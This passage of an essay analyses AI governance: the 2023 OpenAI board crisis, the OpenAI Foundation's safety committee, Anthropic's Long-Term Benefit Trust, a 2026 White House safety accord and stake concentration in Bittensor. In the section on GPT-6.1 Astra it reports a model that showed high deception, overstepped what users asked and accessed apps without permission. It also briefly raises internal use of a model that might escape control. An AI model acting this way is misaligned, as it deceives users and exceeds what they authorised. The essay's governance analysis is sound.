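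The testimony about Altman points to a different kind of central control. A chief executive who decides what the directors hear can weaken the board that is supposed to restrain him. According to Farrow and Marantz, McCauley learned from an employee that Microsoft had launched an early version of ChatGPT in India before a mandatory safety review was finished. Altman had not mentioned the launch during many hours of briefing.

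But these two dangers call for opposite remedies. If Altman was misleading the board, its power to dismiss him was a safeguard that failed. If the directors were the danger, it is reassuring that they had to give way within five days. Tapscott had warned against both boards and chief executives, but in this case weakening the board would have strengthened the chief executive.

The directors also did not behave much like people seizing power. The independent directors held no equity, and they gave up their control without a court fight. The crisis shows that a few people could make very large decisions about AI without consulting anyone, but not that they could keep those decisions from being reversed.

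### The case that dispersed interests had already won

Altman later said on a podcast that the board had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure. A lawyer raised the remark at the trial, according to California Insider. On this view, effective control of OpenAI was already decentralised, because hundreds of employees, several investment firms and a corporate partner together overturned the board's decision without having a vote on the board.

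People outside the boardroom reversed Altman's dismissal without tokens or a blockchain, which is a problem for Gelderman's claim that decentralisation could have protected him. The reversal also undermines the assumption that legal authority over an AI company amounts to control of its technology.

However, the opposition was less dispersed than it appears from the number of signatures. Microsoft, which supplied the compute, had also promised every employee a job, and the staff cited that promise in their letter, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. Without it, threatening to resign would have been riskier, although rivals were also recruiting and Salesforce's chief executive offered to match OpenAI researchers' pay.

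Most employees also had money at stake. Investors had been negotiating to buy staff's shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Kahn reported that the investors were threatening to pull out. An employee could think the dismissal unjust and also want the sale to go ahead, and we cannot tell from a signature which mattered more. Because the 747 signatories shared a financial interest, their signatures should not be counted as independent judgements of whether a chief executive is safe.

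Nadella also wanted more influence. On Monday he called for changes to OpenAI's governance, saying "Surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). At the trial he acknowledged that he and his Microsoft colleagues had discussed 14 possible OpenAI directors in case Altman returned, and had vetoed at least two. He described all this as making suggestions. One candidate later joined the board.

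Power over OpenAI passed from four directors to an alliance of its chief executive, its staff, Microsoft and other investors. More people had influence than before, but few of them were responsible for protecting the public. The directors kept their formal role to the end and voted to rehire Altman and appoint their own successors, but other people had forced that outcome on them.

A decentralised network could face the same pressure. If its members voted to forbid a profitable kind of training, hardware owners and the most skilled engineers could leave and continue it elsewhere. Spreading ownership among thousands of people would help only if no single owner were as hard to replace as Microsoft was.

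### The case that one board was badly prepared

Perhaps a more competent board would have succeeded, and neither central control nor outside pressure was decisive. Sutskever testified that the process "was rushed" because the board was inexperienced, and WIRED reports that he also criticised the legal advice the board received. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. WilmerHale found that the directors had thought the dismissal would ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

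The directors could have prepared better by interviewing the people named in Sutskever's memo and finding a permanent successor before they acted. They could also have given Nadella and the staff concrete examples on the first day. Employees complained in their letter that the board had never provided any written evidence. Because the directors stayed silent, Altman's allies could give their own account of the dismissal. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

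The board had a reason for secrecy, though. If Sutskever was right that Altman would have made the discussions disappear, a slow and open inquiry might have ended before it reached a vote. Removing Altman took all four votes, so he needed to win over only one director. The board may have been unable to take the time to persuade anyone without also giving him time to stop it.

Evidence alone might not have saved the directors either. Murati had supplied most of it and Sutskever had compiled it, yet both supported Altman's return within days. Sutskever explained at the trial that he cared about OpenAI and "didn't want it to be destroyed". If people who believed the accusations preferred to take Altman back, a public memo might not have changed the minds of hundreds of others who feared for the company.

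The directors' mistakes probably made their defeat faster and more complete, but the compute contract and the share sale would have weakened even a well-prepared board. This is an inference that cannot be tested. It supports the premise that corporate boards cannot reliably restrain the people who run AI companies, but only for boards in a similar position. OpenAI's board was unusual because it governed for a nonprofit, while nearly everyone it had to persuade stood to gain from a for-profit business. OpenAI has since restructured, and its compute no longer comes from Microsoft alone.

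### Who would have won a vote?

Advocates of decentralisation want more people to have a say, which raises the question of how a wider vote would have gone in November 2023. Nobody held one, so everything that follows about its likely result is inference.

The staff came closest to holding a vote. In a ballot of all 770, Altman would have been denied a majority only if 362 of the 747 signers, nearly half, had abandoned him. A secret ballot would probably have been closer than the public letter, because colleagues could see who had signed and might have pressured those who had not. But a swing that large is hard to imagine unless the board had revealed something much worse than it did.

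If votes had been allocated by equity, the outcome would have depended on the nonprofit's share, because the directors would have cast its votes. Microsoft, the employees and several other investors wanted Altman back or were content to see him return, so the directors would have lost unless the nonprofit's stake was very large. OpenAI's legal structure did not tie control to financial ownership, which is why the directors could act at all.

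The outcome of a token vote would have depended on who had received the tokens. If OpenAI had sold them to investors and given them to staff, the vote would have been much like an equity vote. If it had distributed them in proportion to compute, as Long proposes for shared training, Microsoft would have held nearly all of them and Nadella could have decided the outcome alone.

Giving tokens to ChatGPT's users might have changed the result, but only if they held far more than 30% of them. Suppose, for illustration, that investors held 40% of the tokens, staff 30% and users 30%. If all the investors' tokens and 97% of the staff's backed Altman, he would have about 69% of the vote before any user voted. There is also no good evidence of what users wanted. Some business customers approached Anthropic and other rivals that Monday, but they wanted a reliable supplier and were not judging Altman.

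Most of these votes would therefore have restored Altman. More probably, voters would never have dismissed him, since the same majority could have defeated the original proposal. A different electorate, such as independent safety researchers or citizens chosen by lot, might have supported the directors because its members would have had no shares to protect. But most crypto networks give voting power to people with a financial stake.

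Whether keeping Altman in his job would have been good for safety depends on whether the accusations were true and how much they mattered. If he was trustworthy, a wider vote would have prevented a damaging mistake, but if he was not, it would have protected him from the few people who had both a duty to restrain him and no financial stake in the result. The hypothetical vote therefore supports decentralisation only for someone who already thinks the directors were wrong.

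### A network without a chief executive

Advocates can reply that this test is unfair because it imagines a network's voters handling a crisis that arose in a company. A transparent network might have no chief executive to dismiss. Members could read the rules and records themselves, so nobody would need to ask whether one man had been candid with a board. Many suppliers would provide the compute, so no single partner could offer to hire the entire staff and give them the machines to continue their work.

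This is a better argument than Gelderman's, and it addresses a weakness that the trial exposed. McCauley and her colleagues relied on Altman for information about the company they governed. If developers had to record every safety review in a permanent log, like the one Clifton and colleagues proposed, the directors could have seen that the review in India was incomplete. They could also have checked whether GPT-4 Turbo had been reviewed without relying on screenshots from Murati. However, a company could keep such a log without decentralised governance.

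Public records would have revealed only some of the alleged misconduct, because many of the accusations were that Altman had told different people different things in private conversations. A blockchain can record who voted and which program ran, but it won't include what a leader promised a colleague over the phone unless somebody writes it down.

A network can also depend on one person even if it has no chief executive. OpenAI's bylaws supported the board's authority, but employees followed Altman because they trusted him or needed him to protect their prospects, and investors had similar reasons. A network's founder may be just as important to its engineers and to the price of its token. Goertzel may be such a figure for Hyperon. Such a person might even be harder to restrain without the office of chief executive, since there would be no formal position from which to dismiss them.

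The claim that a network would have avoided the crisis therefore holds only if the network's leaders could be replaced in practice and no supplier of compute became as important as Microsoft. A network might meet both conditions, but the events at OpenAI don't show that networks do.

### Was a catastrophe at stake?

Nobody has shown that OpenAI was about to release a catastrophically dangerous system in November 2023. Lightcap's memo and the WilmerHale summary deny that safety was the reason for the dismissal. Nadella said that week that the board had not raised any such worry with him. Toner's testimony that there was no single cause is also hard to reconcile with a hidden emergency.

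The directors were worried about the longer term. Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was not conducive to creating safe AGI, because executives could not reach a big goal without correct information. McCauley thought the board needed real oversight when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". If a chief executive conceals a skipped review of a fairly harmless model, the directors have reason to fear that he will do the same with a dangerous one.

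This is consistent with WilmerHale's conclusion. The directors could lose trust in Altman without believing that any existing product was unsafe, and this could still matter for catastrophic risk later. Farrow and Marantz found no single decisive piece of evidence in the memos, only an accumulation of alleged deceptions. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that some directors took the documents as proof that he could not be trusted with humanity's future.

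Altman's return may have changed how OpenAI handled safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. OpenAI disbanded her team in 2024, along with another that studied how to keep future AI systems under human control. It might have done so under the old board too, because it was already becoming more commercial. Campbell's testimony also does not show that disbanding either team made a catastrophe more likely.

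### How much one case can prove

The crisis is a counterexample to the idea that a board's legal right to dismiss a chief executive always gives it the power to do so. A single case cannot show how often boards fail, and the public record is probably skewed towards failures, because outsiders may never hear about it when directors quietly persuade a chief executive to delay a risky model.

The crisis is also weak evidence about whether networks are safer than companies, because no network faced the same test. It supports that claim only to the extent that such a crisis would be more likely if the claim were true, and a company that depended on one supplier and on staff with valuable shares could have had this crisis either way. For example, suppose someone had thought there was a 30% chance that networks are safer, which is odds of 3 to 7. If the crisis were 1.2 times as likely in a world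 where networks are safer, the odds would rise to 3.6 to 7, or a chance of about 34%.

Anyone who considers the crisis much stronger evidence than that would need to explain how a decentralised network would have kept its engineers, or where it would have found another supplier with enough chips.

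## Whether company boards can restrain dangerous AI today

The second premise of the argument for networks is that corporate boards cannot reliably restrain the people who run AI companies. One board failed to do so in November 2023, but since then OpenAI has restructured, Anthropic has gone public with an unusual set of controls, and in September 2026 OpenAI held back a model that had done badly in safety tests.

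### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, after long negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. It received about 26% of the new company's shares, Microsoft got about 27%, and staff and other investors got the rest. The Foundation has more control than a 26% stake would normally give it, because it has the sole right to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them.

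The Foundation's directors choose their own successors. Nearly all of them, including Altman, also sat on the company's board at first, so the people who could dismiss the company's directors were mostly those directors themselves. Delaware's attorney general required the Foundation to have at least two directors within a year who were not on the company's board, but two directors could only raise concerns, not outvote the rest.

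OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. When OpenAI restructured, the committee's chair was Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, who could attend the company's board meetings but not vote. The committee can demand extra safety measures or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. This duty is stricter than the balancing of interests that Delaware law requires from directors of other public benefit corporations.

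The committee has two weaknesses. First, the Foundation's board appoints its members and could presumably replace them, so the committee depends on the goodwill of directors it might have to overrule. Second, its power to halt covers releases, but a company can also use an unreleased model internally to write code or do research, and a system might escape human control at that stage.

It is hard to tell from outside whether the committee has ever used its power or has approved every release. In late 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted one, because its proceedings were confidential.

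### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic says it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust because being a public benefit corporation does not by itself make directors answer to the public. The trust has up to five trustees, who hold no financial stake in the company. Its design let it elect a growing number of directors over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

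The trust now elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, although one of those seats needs a further approval (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). It also has the general power to remove the directors it elects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public. Shareholders elect the other three directors, and the seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of that vote. If most of the founders cannot agree, their votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

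Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. They must notify the board's nominating committee before a new trustee takes office. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, though she cannot veto new trustees.

Anthropic's trustees cannot halt a model themselves. Popular AI notes that the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, so they have to work through the directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (Loops, 2026) adds that the company must warn the trust before certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

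If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they could ask their four directors to stop it, and those four could outvote the other three. If one of the four sided with management, they would lose the vote, but the trustees could then replace that director. In 2023, nobody outside OpenAI's board could replace a director who changed sides.

However, the trust has not always kept its majority. One of its four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and loops found that the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break most ties. For about five months, he, his sister and the investors' representative could have outvoted the trust's directors. Nothing suggests that the two sides disagreed about anything important in that time, but control of the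 board was the trust's main power, and the trust could have restored it by filling the seat.

In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. He now sits on its safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or to have stopped a model through the directors it chose.

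Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees have special shares that carry votes on a few matters. At OpenAI in 2023, the directors gave way only after staff threatened to leave. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's founders and staff together would have a legal route to the same result. He describes the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" and expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay.

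The trust's check on the company is weakest when management and staff both want to release a profitable model, because together they can remove it. There is still a case for letting founders and staff overrule the trust, because its five trustees could also make bad decisions. The trustees pick their own successors, and nobody outside elects them.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking with them. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI had expected a major improvement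 in handling tasks without human help. The model therefore failed at the kind of work it was supposed to be good at.

This is the best public evidence that a company can hold back a frontier model for safety reasons. It is much weaker evidence about boards, because it is not publicly known who made the decision. The public explanation came from Jain, an executive, rather than from Kolter's committee or the directors. Management most likely made the decision, perhaps after consulting the committee.

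If management decided alone, the episode shows that OpenAI's executives were willing to delay this model, but not what would have happened if they had wanted to release it and the committee had objected. If the committee overruled management, this would be the first publicly known case of a board body stopping a frontier model against management's wishes, and strong evidence against the premise. Executives may also have withdrawn the model because they expected the committee to reject it, in which case the committee would have had an effect without voting.

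The decision also cost OpenAI less than it might seem, because the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and still had a new model to sell. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to fix the problem, since customers do not want an assistant that deceives them or opens apps without permission. A harder test would be a model that worked perfectly for paying customers but could also help one of them design a pathogen. OpenAI would then have to give up a product that most buyers liked to protect people who were not its customers.

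OpenAI has not always been so careful. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that the company ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models, raised months before one of them was involved in a serious hack. OpenAI was under far more scrutiny by the time it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The day after it did so, its executives and those of its rivals went to the White House.

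### The White House commitment of September 2026

At that meeting, on 29 September, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon, which own large shares of the world's AI compute, did not sign.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord has four voluntary steps. Each company promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a committee of its board to evaluate the auditor's reports. According to Duball, the controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and the staff who oversee them should have enough authority to act.

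The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

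An outside auditor could fix one problem OpenAI's board had in 2023, when the directors depended on Altman for much of what they knew. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, learned from an employee that Microsoft had launched an early version of ChatGPT in India before a safety review was finished. An auditor could have told the board this. The benefit depends on how freely the auditor can investigate and whether executives can end the contract when they dislike the findings.

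The accord gives directors better information, but none of its published steps requires a company to send its auditor's report to a public authority. If an auditor found that a model was dangerous, the board committee could still release it, and people outside the company might never find out. By contrast, a listed company has to publish its financial auditor's opinion, and a regulator inspects the auditors of American listed companies.

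Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and his administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, negotiated the December deadlines. A government body is therefore following the companies' progress. Outside supervision could still develop, since the signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. For now, the accord relies on the same boards whose reliability is in doubt.

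### Does commercial pressure wear safety mandates down?

Some scholars argue that even a well-designed board will eventually give in to commercial pressure. In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of companies to put profit first even when most of their shareholders would prefer otherwise.

For example, suppose a company's shares are worth $100 each while it takes expensive safety precautions. A takeover bidder offers $110 per share, planning to raise their value to $120 by dropping the precautions, which would do $50 of harm per share to the public. A woman who owns ten of the company's millions of shares dislikes the plan, but she would gain $100 by selling, and her refusal would almost certainly not stop the bid. If the other shareholders reason the same way, the bid succeeds, even though most of them might have voted against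 the harm if given the chance.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned note published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, applied the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic and argued that their unusual structures did not protect them from it. Both companies are, however, well defended against the takeover version. A bidder who bought every ordinary share in Anthropic would have 49.9% of the general vote and could not choose a majority of the board. At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints the directors, whoever owns the shares.

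Suppliers, staff and rivals can also put pressure on a board, and its defences against them are weaker. Zinner reports that Anthropic has roughly $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. Directors who delayed an important model would know that the company still had to pay for chips and data centres.

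Despite these figures, Anthropic's board could afford to wait for some time. The company expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, enough to pay the year's commitments with about $46 billion left over. A long pause would still be very expensive. Google and Amazon, which supply Anthropic's compute and are two of its largest outside shareholders, hold shares without general voting rights. Suppliers have contractual rights, for example if Anthropic fails to pay its rent, but Zinner found no evidence that they had used these rights to influence the company. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the share sale to put increasing pressure on the company's structure.

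Competition is harder to resist because no board controls its rivals. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will lose to competitors unless it uses AI to build better AI, and that it will not slow frontier development on its own. Its directors may think that development is too fast and still conclude that stopping alone would only give the lead to a less careful company. Even wise and honest directors would face this pressure, and so would a decentralised network that had rivals.

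### What else restrains a company

Pressures other than the board can also restrain a company. People can sue it, customers can leave, and staff may not want to work for a firm known for recklessness. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". OpenAI already faces a class action over one of its agents' actions, and state attorneys general can enforce the promises it made when it restructured. These pressures may explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, even if its board did not intervene.

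But they work best against harms that are visible and that fall on people who can respond. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, patients complain, newspapers report it and hospitals change supplier. Customers would not leave a company for secretly using a deceptive model to speed up its own research, because they would not know about it. A reputation for safety also helps little once an engineered pandemic has begun. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks would take robust liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers.

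### How far the second premise holds

Companies can restrain models when their executives want to, as OpenAI's did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But the premise that boards can restrain dangerous AI concerns cases in which the executives want to go ahead and the directors do not. The 2023 crisis is the only well-documented case of such a conflict at a leading AI company, and the directors lost, although the dispute was about a chief executive's honesty rather than a particular model.

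OpenAI and Anthropic now have better tools for a conflict between the board and management than OpenAI had when its board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. OpenAI's safety committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, can block a single release without dismissing anyone, which is much less likely to provoke a staff revolt. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace a director who gives in to management. Neither power is publicly known to have overcome determined opposition from management.

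Other companies have less protection. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chair and chief executive, and he controls a majority of its shareholder votes. Meta's directors can advise him, but he could replace them if they tried to stop him from releasing a model, so for a company like Meta, the second premise comes close to describing the law.

There is therefore good evidence against relying on boards alone to stop a dangerous model. But the newer board structures have hardly been tested, so it is too early to conclude that boards are useless. The most obvious remedies do not require a decentralised network. A law could require auditors to send their reports to a regulator with the power to halt a release, and OpenAI's committee could publish its decisions after a delay.

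## Who controls a decentralised compute network

Moving AI from companies to networks would reduce the danger of concentrated control only if networks spread control over compute, as the argument's third premise claims. Bittensor, which Weiss (2025) describes as a decentralised network of AI projects, is a good test. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) puts the network's market value at about $2.12 billion, the highest of any decentralised AI project. Bittensor's records are public, so outsiders can measure who holds the tokens and who earns the rewards.

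### How Bittensor scores and pays its suppliers

Bittensor consists of separate markets called subnets, each of which pays for one kind of work, such as translation, file storage or answering text prompts. The subnet's creator sets the task and decides how validators should test the work. Suppliers, called miners, compete to do the work, and validators score the results. In a subnet for summarising old letters, for instance, validators might send every miner the same letter and grade the summaries.

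The weight of a validator's scores depends on its stake. Bittensor's *Emissions* explains that each subnet accepts scores only from the accounts with the most stake, up to 128 by default, and ignores any with less than about 1,000 tokens' worth. Stake can be held in TAO, the network's main token, or alpha, the subnet's own token. Each alpha counts as one unit of stake and each TAO as 0.18. Token holders who don't want to score miners themselves can delegate their tokens to a validator, which then scores with the combined stake and shares the earnings.

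About every 72 minutes, a program called Yuma Consensus combines the scores. For each miner, it finds the highest score that validators with about half the stake or more support, and it cuts any higher score down to that level. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* presents this as protection against validators who collude to overrate a favourite miner. Bittensor's documentation gives an example with three validators and three miners:

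| Validator | Stake | Score for Miner 1 | Score for Miner 2 | Score for Miner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B | 35% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| C | 25% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Highest score with majority support | | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share of the miners' pay | | 26.1% | 41.0% | 32.8% |

Validator A gives Miner 1 a score of 0.60, but A has only 40% of the stake. Validator B gives it 0.20, and A and B together hold 75% of the stake, so 0.20 is the highest score that a majority of the stake supports. The program therefore cuts A's score to 0.20. It then multiplies each score by the validator's stake and adds up the results. Miner 1 gets (0.40 × 0.20) + (0.35 × 0.20) + (0.25 × 0.10) = 0.175. The total for all three miners is 0.67, so Miner 1 earns 0.175 ÷ 0.67, or 26.1% of the pay. Without the cut, it would have earned 33.5%.

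This protection fails if one validator has a majority. Suppose A had 51% of the stake, B had 25% and C had 24%, and all three gave the same scores as before. A's stake alone would be enough to support the score of 0.60, so Miner 1's share of the pay would rise to about 50%. The share of Miner 3, which A rated poorly, would fall to about 13%, however good its work was.

Bittensor pays in newly created tokens. By default, 18% of a subnet's payout goes to its owner, 41% to its miners, and 41% to its validators and the people who delegated to them. Validators earn the most when they recognise miners early, before the stake-weighted majority rewards them. This encourages them to test miners carefully, but also to agree with each other. A validator who gave a miner no score because its work was dangerous would earn nothing from that miner's success, and the other validators could keep rewarding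 the miner.

The network creates about 3,600 TAO a day and divides it among subnets mainly by the average price of each subnet's token. Investors who buy a subnet's token therefore raise its income. Bittensor's *Emission* records that from November 2025 to June 2026 the division depended instead on how much TAO people moved into or out of each subnet. Whoever can change this rule can redirect income across the entire network.

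### Who can change the rules

Validators decide which miners earn the most, but they cannot change Bittensor's software. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, that power belongs to a "triumvirate", three cryptographic keys held by the Opentensor Foundation, which developed the network. Bittensor's *Release process* explains that an upgrade takes effect once two of the three keyholders sign it. The foundation appointed the keyholders, and Bittensor's roadmap calls the arrangement a "centralized model" that helped the network get started.

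Under Bittensor's earlier rules, large token holders could vote on the triumvirate's proposals through a senate of up to 12 members, each with more than 2% of the network's stake. Developers have since removed the senate from the software, and by mid-2026 token holders had no vote on the blockchain.

Bittensor's *Governance Plan* describes a replacement in which up to 20 appointed proposers could suggest changes. The triumvirate would have seven days to consider each proposal. If two of its three members approved, the proposal would go to as many as 32 reviewers: the owners of 16 leading subnets and 16 of the largest stakers. The change would take effect within two days unless at least 51% of the reviewers voted against it.

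That system had not taken effect by mid-2026. A later upgrade, version 452, still needed the triumvirate's signatures, according to a notice from RaoFoundation, which publishes the code. Even under the new system, nothing would reach the reviewers without two of the triumvirate's three votes.

Akash, a marketplace for renting ordinary computing power, gives stake a smaller role. A customer posts a job, owners of suitable machines bid for it, and the customer picks a bid. No validator grades the work, so a large token holder cannot steer payments as Validator A could. But under the system Akash launched with, people who stake its token vote on changes to the software in proportion to their stake, and validators vote on behalf of delegators who don't vote themselves. A few large holders could therefore control the market's rules.

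### The Covenant AI dispute

Covenant AI, one of the most prominent developers on Bittensor, trained a language model called Covenant-72B on the network before leaving on 9 April 2026. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping "effective control over the triumvirate" and making changes whenever he liked. Dare also said that Steeves had punished Covenant by suspending payments to its subnets, removing its power to moderate its discussion channels, declaring its infrastructure obsolete, and timing token sales to put pressure on the company. The price of Bittensor's token, TAO, fell from $338 to $285 within two hours.

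Steeves replied the next day. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said he had no power to suspend payments and no privileges beyond those of any token holder. He had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's three subnets because, he said, they were not running and were destroying nearly all of their miners' rewards. The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts, but said Dare had been removing honest criticism. He did not answer the claim that he controlled the triumvirate.

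Bittensor's rules at the time support part of Steeves's account. A subnet's income then depended on how much TAO people were moving in and out, so a large sale would have reduced Covenant's payments without anyone formally suspending them. Under the same rules, a rich investor could hurt a project without holding any office. The public record does not establish whether Steeves meant to punish Covenant.

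The evidence that Steeves controlled the triumvirate is suggestive but weak. *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* cites an analysis claiming that 38 of 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from infrastructure he controlled, and that the other two keyholders signed within minutes. The site that published the analysis launched on the same day as Dare's letter, so it was hardly a neutral source. The keyholders could also have signed quickly because they had already discussed the upgrades privately.

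Steeves, known online as Const, clearly kept a good deal of informal influence. When he stepped down as the foundation's chief executive in February 2026, he said that "not much will change" except his legal authority, and that he would still write the network's code, according to TAO Daily's *Const Follows the Satoshi Arc, Steps Down as CEO of OpenTensor Foundation*. On the evening Covenant left, he announced on social media that Bittensor would tie ownership of a subnet to how long its backers locked up their tokens. Bittensor's release notes list a version of this idea among the changes for July 2026, about three months later. Other developers may have adopted it because they thought it was a good idea, but few people can announce a new rule for a $2 billion network and see it adopted so quickly.

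Even if everything Steeves said was true, two of three appointed keyholders could change the rules for everyone, which is what matters most for the third premise. Steeves seems to have accepted that this should end. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reports that he later set out plans to dissolve the foundation and to introduce the new voting system "this summer". The foundation also planned to spread the computers that maintain the blockchain across several organisations, according to TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search*.

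### Two measures of concentration

The smallest number of holders who together have a majority of the votes is a much better measure of who controls a network than the number of members. Another useful measure is the effective number of voters, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared vote shares. This is the number of voters with equal shares that would give the same concentration of votes. Ten people with 10% each have an effective number of 1 ÷ (10 × 0.1²) = 10, while one person with all the votes has an effective number of 1.

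Suppose ten people hold 30%, 15%, 10%, 8%, 7%, 6%, 6%, 6%, 6% and 6% of a network's tokens. The two largest holders have 45% between them, and the third brings the total to 55%, so a majority takes at least three holders. The squared shares add up to 0.1518, and 1 ÷ 0.1518 is about 6.6, so the votes are about as concentrated as they would be among six or seven equal holders.

Both measures can make a network look more decentralised than it is, because they count accounts and one person can have several. If one person owned the 30% account, the 15% account and one of the 6% accounts, she would have 51% of the votes and could decide every vote alone. The effective number of voters would be about 3.4.

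The measures also assume that everyone votes. The holder with 30% of the tokens could outvote everyone else combined if holders of less than 43% of the remaining tokens took part. Low turnout is a practical concern because many people buy tokens hoping for a profit and have little reason to study software proposals.

### How concentrated Bittensor's stake was

Lui and Sun measured concentration in all 64 subnets active in early 2025. Their 6.7 million daily records run from March 2023 to February 2025 and cover 121,567 wallets, or blockchain accounts. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake, and they held less than half in only three subnets. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could have formed a majority of the stake.

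Stake also predicted pay better than performance did. For miners, the correlation with pay was 0.5 to 0.8 for stake but only 0.1 to 0.3 for performance (1 would be a perfect correlation). For validators, it was 0.80 to 0.95 for stake and about 0.5 for performance. The miners' result is more worrying, because validators' pay depends on stake by design, while miners are supposed to earn money by doing good work.

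Lui and Sun measured miners' performance by a "trust" score that came from the validators, not by checking the quality of the work directly. The score shows whether validators agreed about a miner, and they might agree on a bad answer. Both authors work at FLock.io, which runs its own decentralised AI project and may benefit if Bittensor looks flawed.

The same data look better for Bittensor when it is compared with a corporate board instead of with perfect equality. Lui and Sun report the sum of squared stake shares for validators, the accounts whose scores determine pay. The median across subnets was 0.060, equivalent to about 17 validators with equal stakes. This effective number ranged from about 2 in the most concentrated subnet to about 30 in the least. Most subnets had thousands of tiny accounts, so a small percentage of wallets could still represent more people than sit on a company's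 board.

Concentration was also lower in subnets that were larger or older. This could mean that ownership spreads out as networks grow, though subnets that started with more equal ownership may instead have attracted more members and lasted longer.

These figures may overstate or understate how concentrated control was. Control was more concentrated than they suggest if one person owned several of the largest wallets. But a validator's stake can include tokens from many delegators, who could move them elsewhere if they disliked the validator's scores. The data end the day before Bittensor introduced alpha tokens, which changed how stake counts. Large investors remain important. Yuma, a subsidiary of the investment company Digital Currency Group, has more than $200 million staked on the network, according to Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise*.

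### Voting in other decentralised organisations

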